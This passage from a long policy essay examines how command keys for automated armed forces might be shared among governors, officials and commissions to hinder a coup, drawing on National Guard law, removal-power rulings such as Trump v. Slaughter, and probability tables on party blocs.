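A legislature sometimes has no opposition members. Venezuela's main opposition parties boycotted the 2005 parliamentary election, and the president's supporters won every seat. A rule requiring an opposition legislator's signature would then have blocked every order it covered. That might have been a safe default for armed machines in Venezuelan cities, but a country could not defend its borders under such a rule.

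## Should state governors hold a share?

A governor would be a useful keyholder for orders to use armed machines inside the governor's own state. Governors have no special knowledge of wars abroad or missile defense, and no better claim to a share in those decisions than many other officials. American governors already command their state's National Guard, but federal law lets the president take control of it, and in 2025 President Trump did so against the wishes of three governors.

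### Who commands the National Guard

The Guard is a mostly part-time force with units in every state. Its members can serve under three legal statuses, two of them named after parts of the federal code. The table is based on a comparison published by the Oregon Legislature.

| Position | Who commands | Who pays | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | Allowed if state law permits it |
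| Title 32 | Governor | Federal government | Allowed if state law permits it |
| Title 10 | President | Federal government | Barred unless an exception applies |

The prohibition in the last row comes from the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which forbids federal troops from enforcing the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Troops under a governor's command are exempt, even when the federal government pays them. A president who wants soldiers to help the police therefore has a reason to look for a governor willing to provide them.

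Guard members called up under Title 10 are not part of the state militia during their federal service, as Knight (2026) explained to Vermont's legislature in *Joint Session Testimony*. Some states also have a separate defense force that they pay for themselves and the president cannot take over.

Soldiers change commanders when they receive an order they consider lawful. To transfer command of automated weapons, someone would have to change which signatures the weapons accept. If the president could make that change alone, the president could revoke a governor's share at any time.

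### Two chains of command

The closest thing to joint command between a president and a governor is the dual-status commander, one officer who leads state and federal troops in the same emergency. The governor has to request such a commander and the defense secretary has to approve, according to the U.S. Army's *Nordhaus reinforces National Guard’s Dual Status Commander Role*. The statute, as published on GovInfo, requires the president to authorize the officer's service in both positions and the governor to consent to it. A model agreement from the National Governors Association lets both sides agree orally when time is short and sign the papers later.

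The officer then holds both a state and a federal commission and receives separate orders under each. For example, the officer would assign the Guard to clear roads on the governor's orders and active-duty troops to fly in generators on the Pentagon's. The two chains of command remain separate, and each force usually has its own deputy commander.

Neither side outranks the other. If their orders conflict, the usual agreement requires the commander to tell both superiors and consult lawyers from both sides. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, the commander withdraws from the disputed matter and carries on with everything else while the governor and the defense secretary try to settle it.

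Hurricane Sandy, which struck the New York area in October 2012, was an early test of dual-status commanders, who led the military response in New York and New Jersey. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2013 that the Pentagon had no clear command structure for a disaster covering several states, and that this had left officers unsure of their roles. Ryan Burke and Sue McNeil, who studied the New York response for the Army War College, described active-duty Marines landing on Staten Island without going through the dual-status commander. These were coordination failures among people who shared a goal, so they don't show what happens when a governor and a president have opposing goals.

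Appointing one officer to command both state and federal troops requires the consent of the president and the governor, much like a 2-of-2 threshold, but ordering the troops does not. A governor who objects to a federal mission can keep the state's troops out of it, while the federal troops under the same officer go ahead. In 2011, Congress made a shared commander the usual arrangement for emergencies involving both forces. The same law, in Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024), preserves the president's and the governor's authority over their own forces.

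### The veto that Congress took back

Governors once had a veto over some federal uses of the National Guard. In 1952 Congress allowed the Pentagon to call Guard members to active duty without an emergency, but only with the governor's consent. The consent requirement caused little trouble for three decades, but in 1985 the governors of California and Maine refused to send troops on training missions to Central America, where the Reagan administration's policy was controversial.

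Congress responded the next year with the Montgomery Amendment, which forbade governors to withhold consent because they objected to the location, purpose, type or schedule of a mission abroad. Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota sued after his state's Guard trained in Honduras. An Eighth Circuit panel agreed with him that the Constitution left training to the states, but the full court reversed the panel's decision in *Perpich v. United States Department of Defense*. In 1990 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the amendment.

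The Court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, starts from the fact that everyone who joins a state's Guard also enlists in a reserve of the US Army. Once the federal government calls them up, they are federal soldiers, and the state's constitutional powers over its militia no longer apply to them. Congress had given governors the veto and could take most of it away. A governor could still object that a mission would leave the state short of troops for a local emergency.

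Congress left the veto in place while governors hardly used it, then cut it back within about a year after they did. This fits Ganghof and Eppner's finding that countries tend to weaken vetoes that obstruct the government. A governor's share would face the same risk if it rested on an ordinary statute.

### Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago

On June 7, 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, Trump ordered at least 2,000 members of the California Guard into federal service. Two days later the Pentagon added 2,000 more Guard members and 700 Marines. No president had deployed a state's Guard without the governor's permission since 1965, according to *Court Upholds President’s Control of California Guard*, from the National Guard Association of the United States.

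Trump relied on a statute that lets a president call up the National Guard in case of invasion, rebellion or inability "with the regular forces to execute the laws". The statute requires the orders to go through the governors, and Governor Gavin Newsom argued that this gave him a say. A trial judge ruled for him on June 12, but an appeals court suspended the ruling almost at once. On June 19 the appeals court held that Trump had probably acted lawfully and rejected Newsom's claim to a veto (Turley, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Rules for Trump on National Guard Deployment*). The court said that judges could review the president's decision, but only to see whether it was a plausible reading of the facts and law within "a range of honest judgment", a phrase the Ninth Circuit later repeated in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025).

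That autumn the administration asked two more governors for troops. States United's *Backgrounder*, a chronology by an advocacy group, records that Governor Tina Kotek of Oregon had 12 hours to call up the Guard herself before the president did so, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois had two hours. Both declined, but the administration federalized their troops. When a judge blocked the use of Oregon's Guard in Portland, the administration sent Guard members from California and Texas, and the judge issued a second order covering every state's troops.

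In Chicago the trial judge, April Perry, found the government's account of the protests unreliable. Two sworn declarations described arrests of armed people who had assaulted agents, but omitted that grand juries had refused to indict at least three of those arrested. The surveillance court in the Carter Page case had also received a government file with important facts missing, but Perry, unlike that court, heard from the other side as well.

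In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Supreme Court left Perry's order in place on other grounds, by six votes to three on December 23. The Court reasoned that "regular forces" probably means the professional military, not immigration agents. The statute would then require that the president be unable to execute the laws with the military, a condition that makes sense only where the military may lawfully execute them. The government had identified no law that allowed the military to do so in Illinois. The ruling was preliminary, and the Court did not decide how far judges may question a president's findings.

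Trump then gave up the three deployments but promised to return, perhaps "in a much different and stronger form". California regained control of its troops on December 31. On October 23, 2026, a divided appeals panel ruled that the Los Angeles call-up had probably been illegal from the start. According to the governor's press release, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), the panel found that the claim of a rebellion was not even a plausible assessment. Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reports that the panel also found a violation of the separation of powers. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, points out that the ruling had little immediate effect by then, but he expects it to matter in later disputes.

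Trial judges ruled against the president within six days in all three states. In Oregon and Illinois, the rulings largely kept the troops off the streets. In Los Angeles, troops stayed for about six months, and the appeals court took 16 months to reach its later conclusion. If the troops had been machines that needed Newsom's signature, they would not have deployed, even if Trump had been right about the danger.

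The Supreme Court's order also left open the use of the Insurrection Act, which it did not address. The Act is a group of old laws that let a president use troops at home against rebellion and some other obstructions of the law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result but not the full reasoning, warned that the ruling could lead presidents to use the regular military more and the Guard less. Courts have yet to settle how much to defer to a president who invokes the Act. Braver (2026) argues in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* that any court deciding this must engage with the law's history.

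Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* recounts that the administration argued in its brief to the Supreme Court that Guard members were better suited to American streets than professional soldiers because of their local knowledge and community ties. That argument counts against using an automated force, which would have no such ties. Requiring a governor's signature would preserve some local judgment about the force's use, though much less than thousands of Guard members who live in the state would provide.

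### Washington and the willing governors

Washington, D.C., the city a plotter would most want to control, has no governor. Its National Guard reports to the president, who sent it onto the streets in August 2025. By the end of the month, seven governors had sent more than 1,300 troops of their own to join it. These troops formally remained under their governors' command, and the US Marshals deputized them for police work.

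A trial judge found the deployment illegal that November. An appeals court let it continue, partly because the president has unusual powers over a federal district. The force reached about 5,000 in the summer of 2026, and the administration has extended the mission to January 2029, according to ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital* (2026). The appeals court heard arguments on October 14.

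Governors have also invited such deployments to their own states. American Oversight reports that governors kept command of the troops in Memphis and New Orleans while the federal government paid. Troops were still in New Orleans in April 2026.

A rule requiring the signature of any one governor would be nearly worthless, because a president can usually find one who agrees. The signature has to come from the governor of the state where the machines will operate. Protect Democracy's *Domestic Military Deployment Reforms* supports a similar rule for human troops: Guard units on federally funded duty could cross a state line only if the leaders of both states approved. It also backs a bill to give the mayor of Washington, D.C., control of the city's Guard. For an automated army, someone must hold the capital's share, and the mayor is the obvious candidate. But Congress has much more power over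 Washington's government than over a state's, so a Congress friendly to the president could abolish the mayor's share or even the office.

### What a governor would add

Governors answer to their own states' voters and a president cannot dismiss them, which would greatly strengthen their independence as key holders. There are also nearly always some governors from the party opposing the president. In 2026 Democrats governed 24 of the 50 states under a Republican president, so a plotter would have faced an opposition holder in almost half the states, without any law having to define who counts as the opposition.

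The governor's greater advantage is information, because a governor can ask the state police, the mayors and the local hospitals what is happening. In the earlier example of a falsified file, a plotting president who needed approval from any three of four other holders succeeded 95% of the time. The rule could instead replace one of the four with the state's governor and always require the governor's signature. If the governor knows that the streets are quiet and approves only 10% of the time, the president's chance of success falls to 9.7%.

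This protection disappears when the governor supports the president. The federal government can also pressure governors who do not. A state that fails to follow federal requirements for its Guard can lose federal support for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Control of the National Guard Not in Federal Service*. A governor who refused to sign might put the state's federal money at risk.

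The weapons would also need to determine which state they were in. Satellite positioning signals are faint and fairly easy to fake, and the federal government runs the American system. A plotter could try to make a machine that had crossed from Indiana into Illinois record its location as Indiana. Separate keys for the forces based in each region would make this harder, because a force would need a new signed authorization before it could leave its region.

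The Constitution gives governors a stronger claim to a share than it gives legislators or judges. Article IV obliges the federal government to protect a state against "domestic Violence" when its legislature, or its governor if the legislature cannot meet, asks for help. The Insurrection Act likewise requires a state's request before the president may help suppress an insurrection against the state's own government. In a December 2025 statement, a judge of the Ninth Circuit (2025) cited this history in urging colleagues to reconsider their deference to presidents who send the Guard into a state that objects.

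The Insurrection Act lets a president act without a state's request when federal law meets resistance. A governor's veto over federal forces would then probably face the same constitutional objection as a veto held by an executive officer whom the president could not dismiss. Congress might do better to make the governor's signature a condition on when federal machines may operate inside a state, and to provide another way to meet that condition. In *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, McCord (2026) proposes replacing the present laws with a single statute that has enforceable limits and judicial review. That statute would be a natural place for the condition.

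### Little Rock and governors who defied the courts

The strongest objection to a governor's share comes from the civil rights era. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered their admission. He withdrew the Guard after a judge ordered him to stop. When the students returned on September 23, a mob gathered and police removed them for their safety. The next day President Eisenhower invoked the Insurrection Act, put the whole Arkansas Guard under federal command and sent about 1,000 paratroopers. On September 25 the students entered the school under military escort.

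Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas would never have signed President Eisenhower's 1957 order federalizing the state's National Guard during the desegregation of Little Rock Central High School. Governors Ross Barnett of Mississippi and George Wallace of Alabama probably would not have signed President Kennedy's orders in 1962 and 1963, when he used federal troops and federalized Guard units to get Black students into state universities. In 1965, President Johnson used the Alabama Guard to protect civil rights marchers after Wallace had refused to do so. In all of these cases, a governor's veto would have protected segregation from the federal courts.

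These governors were defying court orders, so judges had already examined the dispute. This suggests that a panel of judges could give the state's consent when a governor refuses. The table covers only this part of the approval rule, before the president and the other holders sign. The independent governor, the president's ally and the panel of three judges have the same error rates as in earlier examples, and the defiant governor approves nothing.

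| Governor | Improper deployment approved: governor only | Improper deployment approved: governor or judges | Justified deployment blocked: governor only | Justified deployment blocked: governor or judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 12.5% | 10% | 0.3% |
| President's ally | 80% | 80.6% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Defiant | 0% | 2.8% | 100% | 2.8% |

Adding the judges slightly reduces protection against improper deployments but almost removes the problem of the defiant governor. It does not solve the problem of the president's ally, so the rule would still need other holders from outside the president's party. The figures also assume that the judges hear from both sides, because otherwise the governor's better information would go unused.

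Germany gives its states a weaker, collective power. Its constitution allows the federal government to use the army against organized armed insurgents in a grave emergency, but the government must stop if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, demands it. The states cannot prevent such a deployment, and no state can end it alone. Germany has never used the army under this provision, so the power is untested. An American version could let a majority of governors halt a domestic operation anywhere, including in Washington, which has no governor.

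Faubus also used troops of his own. If states buy armed machines for their National Guard units or state defense forces, each governor could gain sole authority over a small automated army, and the president could not lawfully take over the state defense forces. Fifty such armies might make a national coup harder, but each would need its own approval rule. Without one, a governor could use the army against the state legislature, as a president might use federal forces against Congress.

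## Can a holder who can be dismissed act independently?

If the president can dismiss a keyholder at will, the keyholder's refusal blocks an order only until a more willing replacement takes over. Suppose a plotting president needs any three of four other holders, each of whom approves an improper order 10% of the time. As calculated earlier, the plot succeeds in 0.37% of cases. Now let the president replace anyone who refuses with an ally who approves 80% of the time. Each seat then approves with probability 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.8) = 82%, and the plot succeeds 85% of the time. With a second round of replacements it succeeds 99% of the time, so the threshold does little more than delay the president.

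### The Saturday Night Massacre

A president who can dismiss officials for refusing an order can sometimes find a replacement who will comply within hours. On October 20, 1973, President Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Cox had subpoenaed recordings of Nixon's conversations and rejected an offer of edited summaries. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would remove Cox only for extraordinary improprieties, and he resigned rather than carry out the order. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. Solicitor General Robert Bork, who was next in line, became acting attorney general and dismissed Cox the same evening.

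The two refusals delayed Cox's firing by a few hours. Bork thought the order was lawful, and Nixon had not picked him for the task as a loyalist. Bork later said that Richardson had urged him to stay so that the Justice Department would still have a leader. If the attorney general had held a share of a command key, that share would have passed through three people in one day.

The refusals did Nixon far more political damage. Hundreds of thousands of telegrams reached Washington, and members of the House introduced resolutions to impeach him. On October 23 he agreed to hand over the recordings. He also accepted a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, under a regulation stating that Jaworski would not be dismissed without the consensus of eight senior members of Congress. Jaworski went to court for more recordings and won, and Nixon resigned the following August.

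A holder who is willing to lose the job can therefore force a president to act in public. This worked in 1973 because Congress, the courts and the press were still functioning three days later. A president who obtained the last signature needed for an automated coup might leave them unable to respond.

### The end of protection for most commissioners

Congress used to be able to protect some officials from this kind of pressure. The statute for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, let the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that officials cannot be expected to stay independent of someone who can dismiss them at will. Congress went on to create dozens of agencies with similar protections.

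In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the statute's causes for removal and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by the 1935 decision. On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

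Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, and other executive officers use it on the president's behalf. In his view, the president therefore cannot be responsible for what they do without being able to dismiss them at will. He cited the first Congress, which set up the earliest departments in 1789 assuming that the president could remove their heads. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the majority considered executive work.

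Roberts's account of the founding is a particular problem for a commission of keyholders. After independence, almost every state had a governor who could act only with a council's consent. Roberts wrote that the framers knew the faults of this arrangement and deliberately chose a different one. A president who needs several officials' signatures before using the army would be in much the same position as those governors. A court that accepted this history might object to the required signatures themselves, even if the president could dismiss every signatory.

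Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the three dissenters that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. On her reading, the debate of 1789 settled whether the president needed the Senate's consent to remove an officer, but not whether Congress could limit the reasons for removal. She also pointed out that Congress and presidents had been creating commissions with such limits since 1887. But she accepted that the Court could step in if a law kept a president from carrying out constitutional duties in war or foreign affairs. Some of the dissenters might therefore also have voted against such limits for keyholders for the armed forces.

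### Why the Federal Reserve was different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud before she joined the board. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history. The seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the law allows their removal only "for cause".

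The majority held that judges may review whether a president has sufficient cause, and that a governor must have a chance to see and answer the evidence before being dismissed. Otherwise any past misstep could become a pretext for dismissal, and governors would vote with that in mind. Keyholders whom a president could dismiss would face the same pressure. Some would sign to keep their jobs, and the public would never see a dismissal.

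The exception for the Federal Reserve rests on history. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the first Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private stockholders, and that the majority placed the Federal Reserve in this tradition. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

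The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts may now look for similar precedents from the founding era when they assess other officials' protections against dismissal. Keyholders have one possible precedent in the 1792 militia law, under which a president needed a judge's certificate. Because the president could not dismiss that judge, this short-lived requirement might help defend an independent keyholder for deployments at home. It does not support one for wars abroad, where early presidents commanded without such a check.

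### What the Court left open

*Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress may still protect inferior officers, who work under a superior other than the president, from dismissal. The main precedent in their favour is a military case, *United States v. Perkins* (1886). The navy had discharged a young engineer in peacetime without a court-martial, and the Supreme Court held that Congress could restrict such dismissals.

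This opening is probably too narrow to cover keyholders. A holder adds a check only if no superior can overrule the holder's refusal, but a holder with that power is probably not an inferior officer. The Court held in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) that inferior officers cannot have the final word on behalf of the executive branch.

The Court also set aside the question of courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. The five civilian judges of another such court, the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, are plausible key holders because they know military law and have some independence. They serve 15-year terms, no more than three may come from one party, and the president can remove them only for specified causes after a hearing. But any protection they keep would depend on their work as judges. If they began approving military operations, a president could argue that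 they were exercising executive power and could be dismissed like anyone else.

Paul Weiss, a law firm, expects further litigation over which agencies count as executive. There is little doubt that a commission that approves the use of force would count, because sending machines into a city is executive work if regulating advertisements is. The Court would almost certainly strike down a law protecting the commission's members from dismissal unless it recognized another historical exception.

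### An officer's commission and an officer's post

Military officers have legal protection against dismissal from the armed forces, but not against removal from a particular job. In peacetime, federal law generally allows a commissioned officer to be dismissed from the service only through a general court-martial. In wartime the president can order the dismissal directly, and the officer can then demand a trial. But a president can relieve an officer of a particular command at any time. President Truman removed General Douglas MacArthur from his commands in 1951, during the Korean War, but MacArthur remained a five-star general.

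A share of a command key would normally belong to a post, such as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and would pass to each new holder of that post. By law, the chairman has a four-year term but serves at the president's pleasure. Generals usually keep their third and fourth stars only while they hold a post of that rank, so a general who loses the post often has to retire.

On February 21, 2025, Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Charles Q. Brown, 16 months into his term. The same evening, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the head of the navy and the air force's second-ranking general, and announced he was replacing the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force. Hegseth said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as roadblocks. In April Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who led both Cyber Command and the National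 Security Agency, and in August the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his post.

These dismissals did not set off a crisis like that of 1973, probably in part because the public knew of no specific order that the officers had refused. A president who wants compliant keyholders would therefore do better to replace the current ones before giving an order they might refuse.

The lawyers' case is the most worrying for a scheme that gives a share of the key to a senior military lawyer. The law against interfering with these lawyers' advice stayed in force, but it did not protect them from dismissal.

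Assigning a share to a named officer for a fixed term, instead of to a post, would give the holder more protection, because an officer's commission is harder to take away than a post. The law would also have to forbid superiors from ordering the officer to sign. But after *Slaughter*, a president could plausibly argue that a general who holds part of the power to command must be as easy to relieve as any other commander.

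### Dismissing a holder without replacing one

Under a fixed threshold, a president gains nothing from a dismissal alone, because an empty seat has the same effect as a refusal. The president also has to fill the seat with someone who will sign. Congress has firmer authority over appointments, because the Constitution gives the Senate a role in them, and Roberts acknowledged in *Slaughter* that the Senate may decline to confirm the president's choices.

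Confirmation is a modest obstacle when the president's party controls the Senate. Trump chose Dan Caine, a retired general, to succeed Brown. Caine had held none of the posts the law normally requires, so Trump used his power to waive the requirement. The Senate confirmed Caine by 60 votes to 25, seven weeks after Brown's dismissal.

Acting officials are the larger loophole. The vice chairman filled in for Brown during those seven weeks, much as Bork had filled in for Richardson. For many civilian posts, a 1998 law allows a deputy, another Senate-confirmed official or a senior employee of the same agency to serve temporarily, generally for up to 210 days. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers vacancies a president creates by dismissal. It does not apply to members of commissions that run independent agencies. Congress could therefore close much of the loophole by giving shares to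 commissioners instead of department heads and barring acting officials from using a share. It would also need to bar anyone appointed temporarily while the Senate is in recess.

Two agencies show why the required number of signatures has to stay fixed. The National Labor Relations Board needs three members to decide cases. Trump dismissed one in January 2025, leaving two, and the board could not do so for most of the year. The FTC bases its quorum only on the members in office, so after Trump dismissed its Democratic members, the two Republicans continued to act.

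### Supermajorities on a balanced commission

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still limit a president's control of a commission by requiring a supermajority for it to act. On most commissions the president's party may hold only a bare majority of the seats, so the commission would need the consent of at least one member from the minority.

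Sotomayor warned that a president can evade party balance by dismissing everyone from the other party. This can also defeat a supermajority rule, depending on how Congress words it. Suppose a commission has three members from the president's party, who each approve an improper order 80% of the time, and two from the opposition, who each approve it 10% of the time. Congress could always require four signatures, or it could require signatures from two-thirds of the members in office, which means four of the original five but only two of the three who remain if the president dismisses the opposition.

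| Opposition members | Improper order approved: four signatures always required | Improper order approved: two-thirds of members in office |
|---|---|---|
| Both remain | 10% | 10% |
| Both dismissed, seats left empty | 0% | 90% |
| One replaced by a nominal opponent | 45% | 45% |
| Both replaced by nominal opponents | 74% | 74% |

The fixed number prevents the simple evasion, but the president could still nominate nominal members of the other party who approve improper orders as often as the president's allies do. The opposition's leaders in Congress could draw up a list of candidates for those seats, though a president would probably challenge any law that made the list binding.

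If the number of votes required is fixed, dismissing two members also blocks every order, including justified ones. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all. A trade commission can postpone a case for a few months, but an army may have to respond to an attack while two seats are empty. A supermajority rule therefore suits domestic deployments better than defense.

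A voting rule for the army also has a legal weakness. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. But agencies get their powers from Congress, and a president's power to command the forces comes from the Constitution. A president could therefore accept a voting rule for the FTC and still reject one for the army.

### Seats the president cannot refill

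Another way to make dismissal useless is to give shares to people whose main office the president does not fill. In 1790 Congress created a commission to reduce the national debt and put the vice president and the chief justice on it with three cabinet members. In *Slaughter*, Roberts and Sotomayor disagreed about how independent this commission was. Roberts wrote that the president could have removed the vice president and the chief justice from the commission, though not from their own offices. Sotomayor replied that no president is known to have done so, and that removing them would only have left the commission short of members, because the president could not appoint another vice president or chief justice, but Roberts saw no constitutional problem in that.

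One advantage of the nuclear proposals that give the vice president a veto is that a president cannot dismiss the vice president. But on Roberts's reasoning, the president could probably take away the vice president's share. Doing so would not help a plotter if the threshold were fixed, because the seat would stay empty. The precedent is imperfect, though, since an empty seat on the debt commission did not prevent the president from using the army.

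State governors offer stronger protection because they are not the president's subordinates. *Slaughter* does not affect their tenure, although it gives presidents another argument against needing anyone's consent. Legislators would be equally secure, but the Constitution almost certainly bars them from holding a binding share. Countries that let legislators or independent officials take part in command avoid this problem, provided the executive cannot change those officeholders' tenure by ordinary law.

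### A delay before a new share works

The weapons could be designed to delay a replacement. A dismissed holder's share would stop working at once, but the new holder's would start working only after, say, 30 days. The president would have to dismiss the reluctant holder in public and then wait. In 1973 public anger changed Nixon's mind within three days. In Cook's case, a judge blocked her dismissal 15 days after it was announced. With a 30-day delay, either response would have come before the new holder's share worked, though a court could help only a holder whose tenure the law still protected.

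Holders also die or fall ill, and a 30-day gap could then be dangerous. A deputy whom the Senate has already confirmed could take over immediately in those cases but not after a dismissal. Otherwise, a president could dismiss the holder and get the deputy's signature the same night. A resignation should count as a dismissal, because a president can pressure someone to resign.

If one Pentagon office can update the list of valid shares, the president can order that office to skip the waiting period. The machines should therefore enforce the waiting period themselves, and changing it should be as hard as changing the thresholds.

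A delay of this length would not stop a president who replaced the holders in the first year of a term and gave the order in the third. Long, staggered terms work better against that strategy when the law can secure them. With seven seats and 14-year terms, one seat opens every two years, so a president who serves eight years would normally fill four. If an order needed five signatures, those four appointees could not authorize it alone, even if all were loyal.

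### The case for letting voters decide

Protecting holders from dismissal makes them less accountable to voters, a problem central to Roberts's argument. When one elected president is in charge, he wrote, people know whom to thank, blame and vote out. If a holder with ten years left to serve blocked the defense of a city, voters could not remove that holder, and the president could blame the holder for the president's own failures.

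This objection is persuasive for defense against an outside attack but much weaker for the orders a coup would need, because a president who uses machines to occupy the legislature may also cancel the election at which voters would have responded. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, wrote separately that electoral accountability cannot be the only safeguard, although his concern was the lawmaking and judicial powers that presidents would now control through the agencies. A reasonable compromise would protect holders who approve domestic deployments from dismissal by the president and let the president choose freely among advisers on everything else. Congress could still impeach a holder who abused the position. If the holders were executive officers, protecting them from dismissal would probably require a constitutional amendment in the United States.

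If key holders lack secure tenure, shared approval could make abuse easier to excuse. Roberts quoted Charles Pinckney, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, who warned that an able council would thwart an executive and a weak one would shelter him. A president who replaces reluctant holders before ordering machines into a city can show the public four other signatures, while one who gives the order alone has sole responsibility for it.

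## What happens when one party controls several branches?

Dividing key shares among branches restrains a president only if some holders would refuse what the others want, and holders from the same party often agree. Three holders who always decide alike provide no more restraint than one. In the United States, the president's party controlled both chambers of Congress for about 18 of the 58 years from January 1969 to January 2027, including the last two. Elections change party control, so an approval rule that is strong in one year can be nearly worthless in another.

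### Parties instead of branches

Madison expected officials to defend the powers of their own branch. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that the rise of parties soon overtook this design. A senator's career depends more on the party's success than on the Senate's power, so senators tend to help a president of their own party and obstruct one from the other. The branches compete roughly as Madison hoped when different parties hold Congress and the presidency, but mostly cooperate when one party holds both, even though the constitutional text is the same.

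Justice Jackson wrote in the 1952 steel seizure case that party loyalties, "sometimes more binding than law", extend a president's control into other branches.

One reply is that parties are less united than this suggests. *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (Elinson 2023) argues that scholars who focus on fights between the parties underestimate the constitutional importance of fights within them. For example, in 1937 President Roosevelt proposed adding up to six justices to the Supreme Court. His fellow Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate, but the Senate sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20.

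Another reply, the Constitutionalist's blog post *Separation of Powers?* (2021), argues that members of Congress should protect its powers whoever is president. It calls members who do so only against the other party "situational constitutionalists" and treats their behaviour as a breakdown of the system. Levinson and Pildes could accept this standard and still be right about how most members behave, and whoever allocates key shares has to plan for that behaviour.

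The effect also depends on a country's electoral system. *Political Parties, Voting Systems, and the Separation of Powers* argues that parties and voting rules can unite or divide branches in ways the constitution does not. A German chancellor who needs a coalition partner may face more resistance inside the cabinet than an American president faces from a Congress of the same party.

### Three holders who always agree

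Suppose five holders each approve 10% of improper orders and 90% of justified ones, as in earlier examples, but three of them always decide together. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, this bloc can approve any order, and the other two holders can approve nothing without it. An improper order therefore succeeds 10% of the time, up from 0.86% with five independent holders. Under 4-of-5, the bloc also needs at least one of the other two:

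P(improper order approved) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²) = 1.9%

P(justified order blocked) = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.1²) = 10.9%

Under the rule in the table's fourth row, one of the three signatures must come from a particular holder outside the bloc. The rules in the fifth and sixth rows add two more independent holders.

| Rule | Improper order approved: all independent | Improper order approved: bloc of three approves 10% | Improper order approved: bloc of three approves 80% | Justified order blocked: bloc of three |
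|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 1.9% | 15% | 10.9% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 27% |
| 3-of-5 including a named outsider | 0.52% | 1% | 8% | 19% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 3.4% | 28% | 3.4% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 4.2% | 10.3% |

If the largest bloc has b members, it can approve an order alone whenever b is at least k. The threshold must therefore exceed the largest bloc:

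k > b

The bloc can also stop any order by itself unless the other n − b holders can reach the threshold without it, which requires k ≤ n − b. Preventing the bloc from issuing orders alone requires k > b, and both conditions can hold only if n > 2b. With a bloc of three, a group of five cannot meet both conditions, but a group of seven can if the threshold is four.

A threshold one above the bloc's size is a bare minimum. If all three members of the bloc are certain to sign, a 4-of-7 rule requires only one of the four outsiders, and at least one signs 34% of the time. A 5-of-7 rule requires two outsiders, and at least two sign only 5.2% of the time.

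### Orders that keep a party in power

A bloc's average error rate is a poor guide to how it would respond to a coup. Suppose a bloc approves 5% of improper orders that do nothing for its party, and 80% of those that would keep the party in power. If one improper order in fifteen would keep the party in power, the bloc approves 10% of improper orders overall, but the chance that it would approve a coup to keep its party in power is 80%.

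The closest recent American evidence comes from the night of January 6, 2021, when Congress counted the electoral votes that made Joe Biden president. Some Republicans objected to Pennsylvania's electoral votes, and rejecting them would have helped their party keep the presidency. House Republicans voted 138 to 64 to reject them (about 68%), while 7 of 51 Senate Republicans voted to reject them (about 14%). Vice President Mike Pence had already refused President Trump's request to reject electoral votes himself.

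These figures are poor estimates of how the same people would answer an order to use force. Everyone knew the objection would fail, so members could vote for it in protest without changing the outcome. Still, the figures suggest that 10% is too low for many politicians and that members of one party can differ widely. Pence's refusal shows that a president's running mate can sometimes act independently, although an approval rule should not depend on it.

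### Party and the use of force

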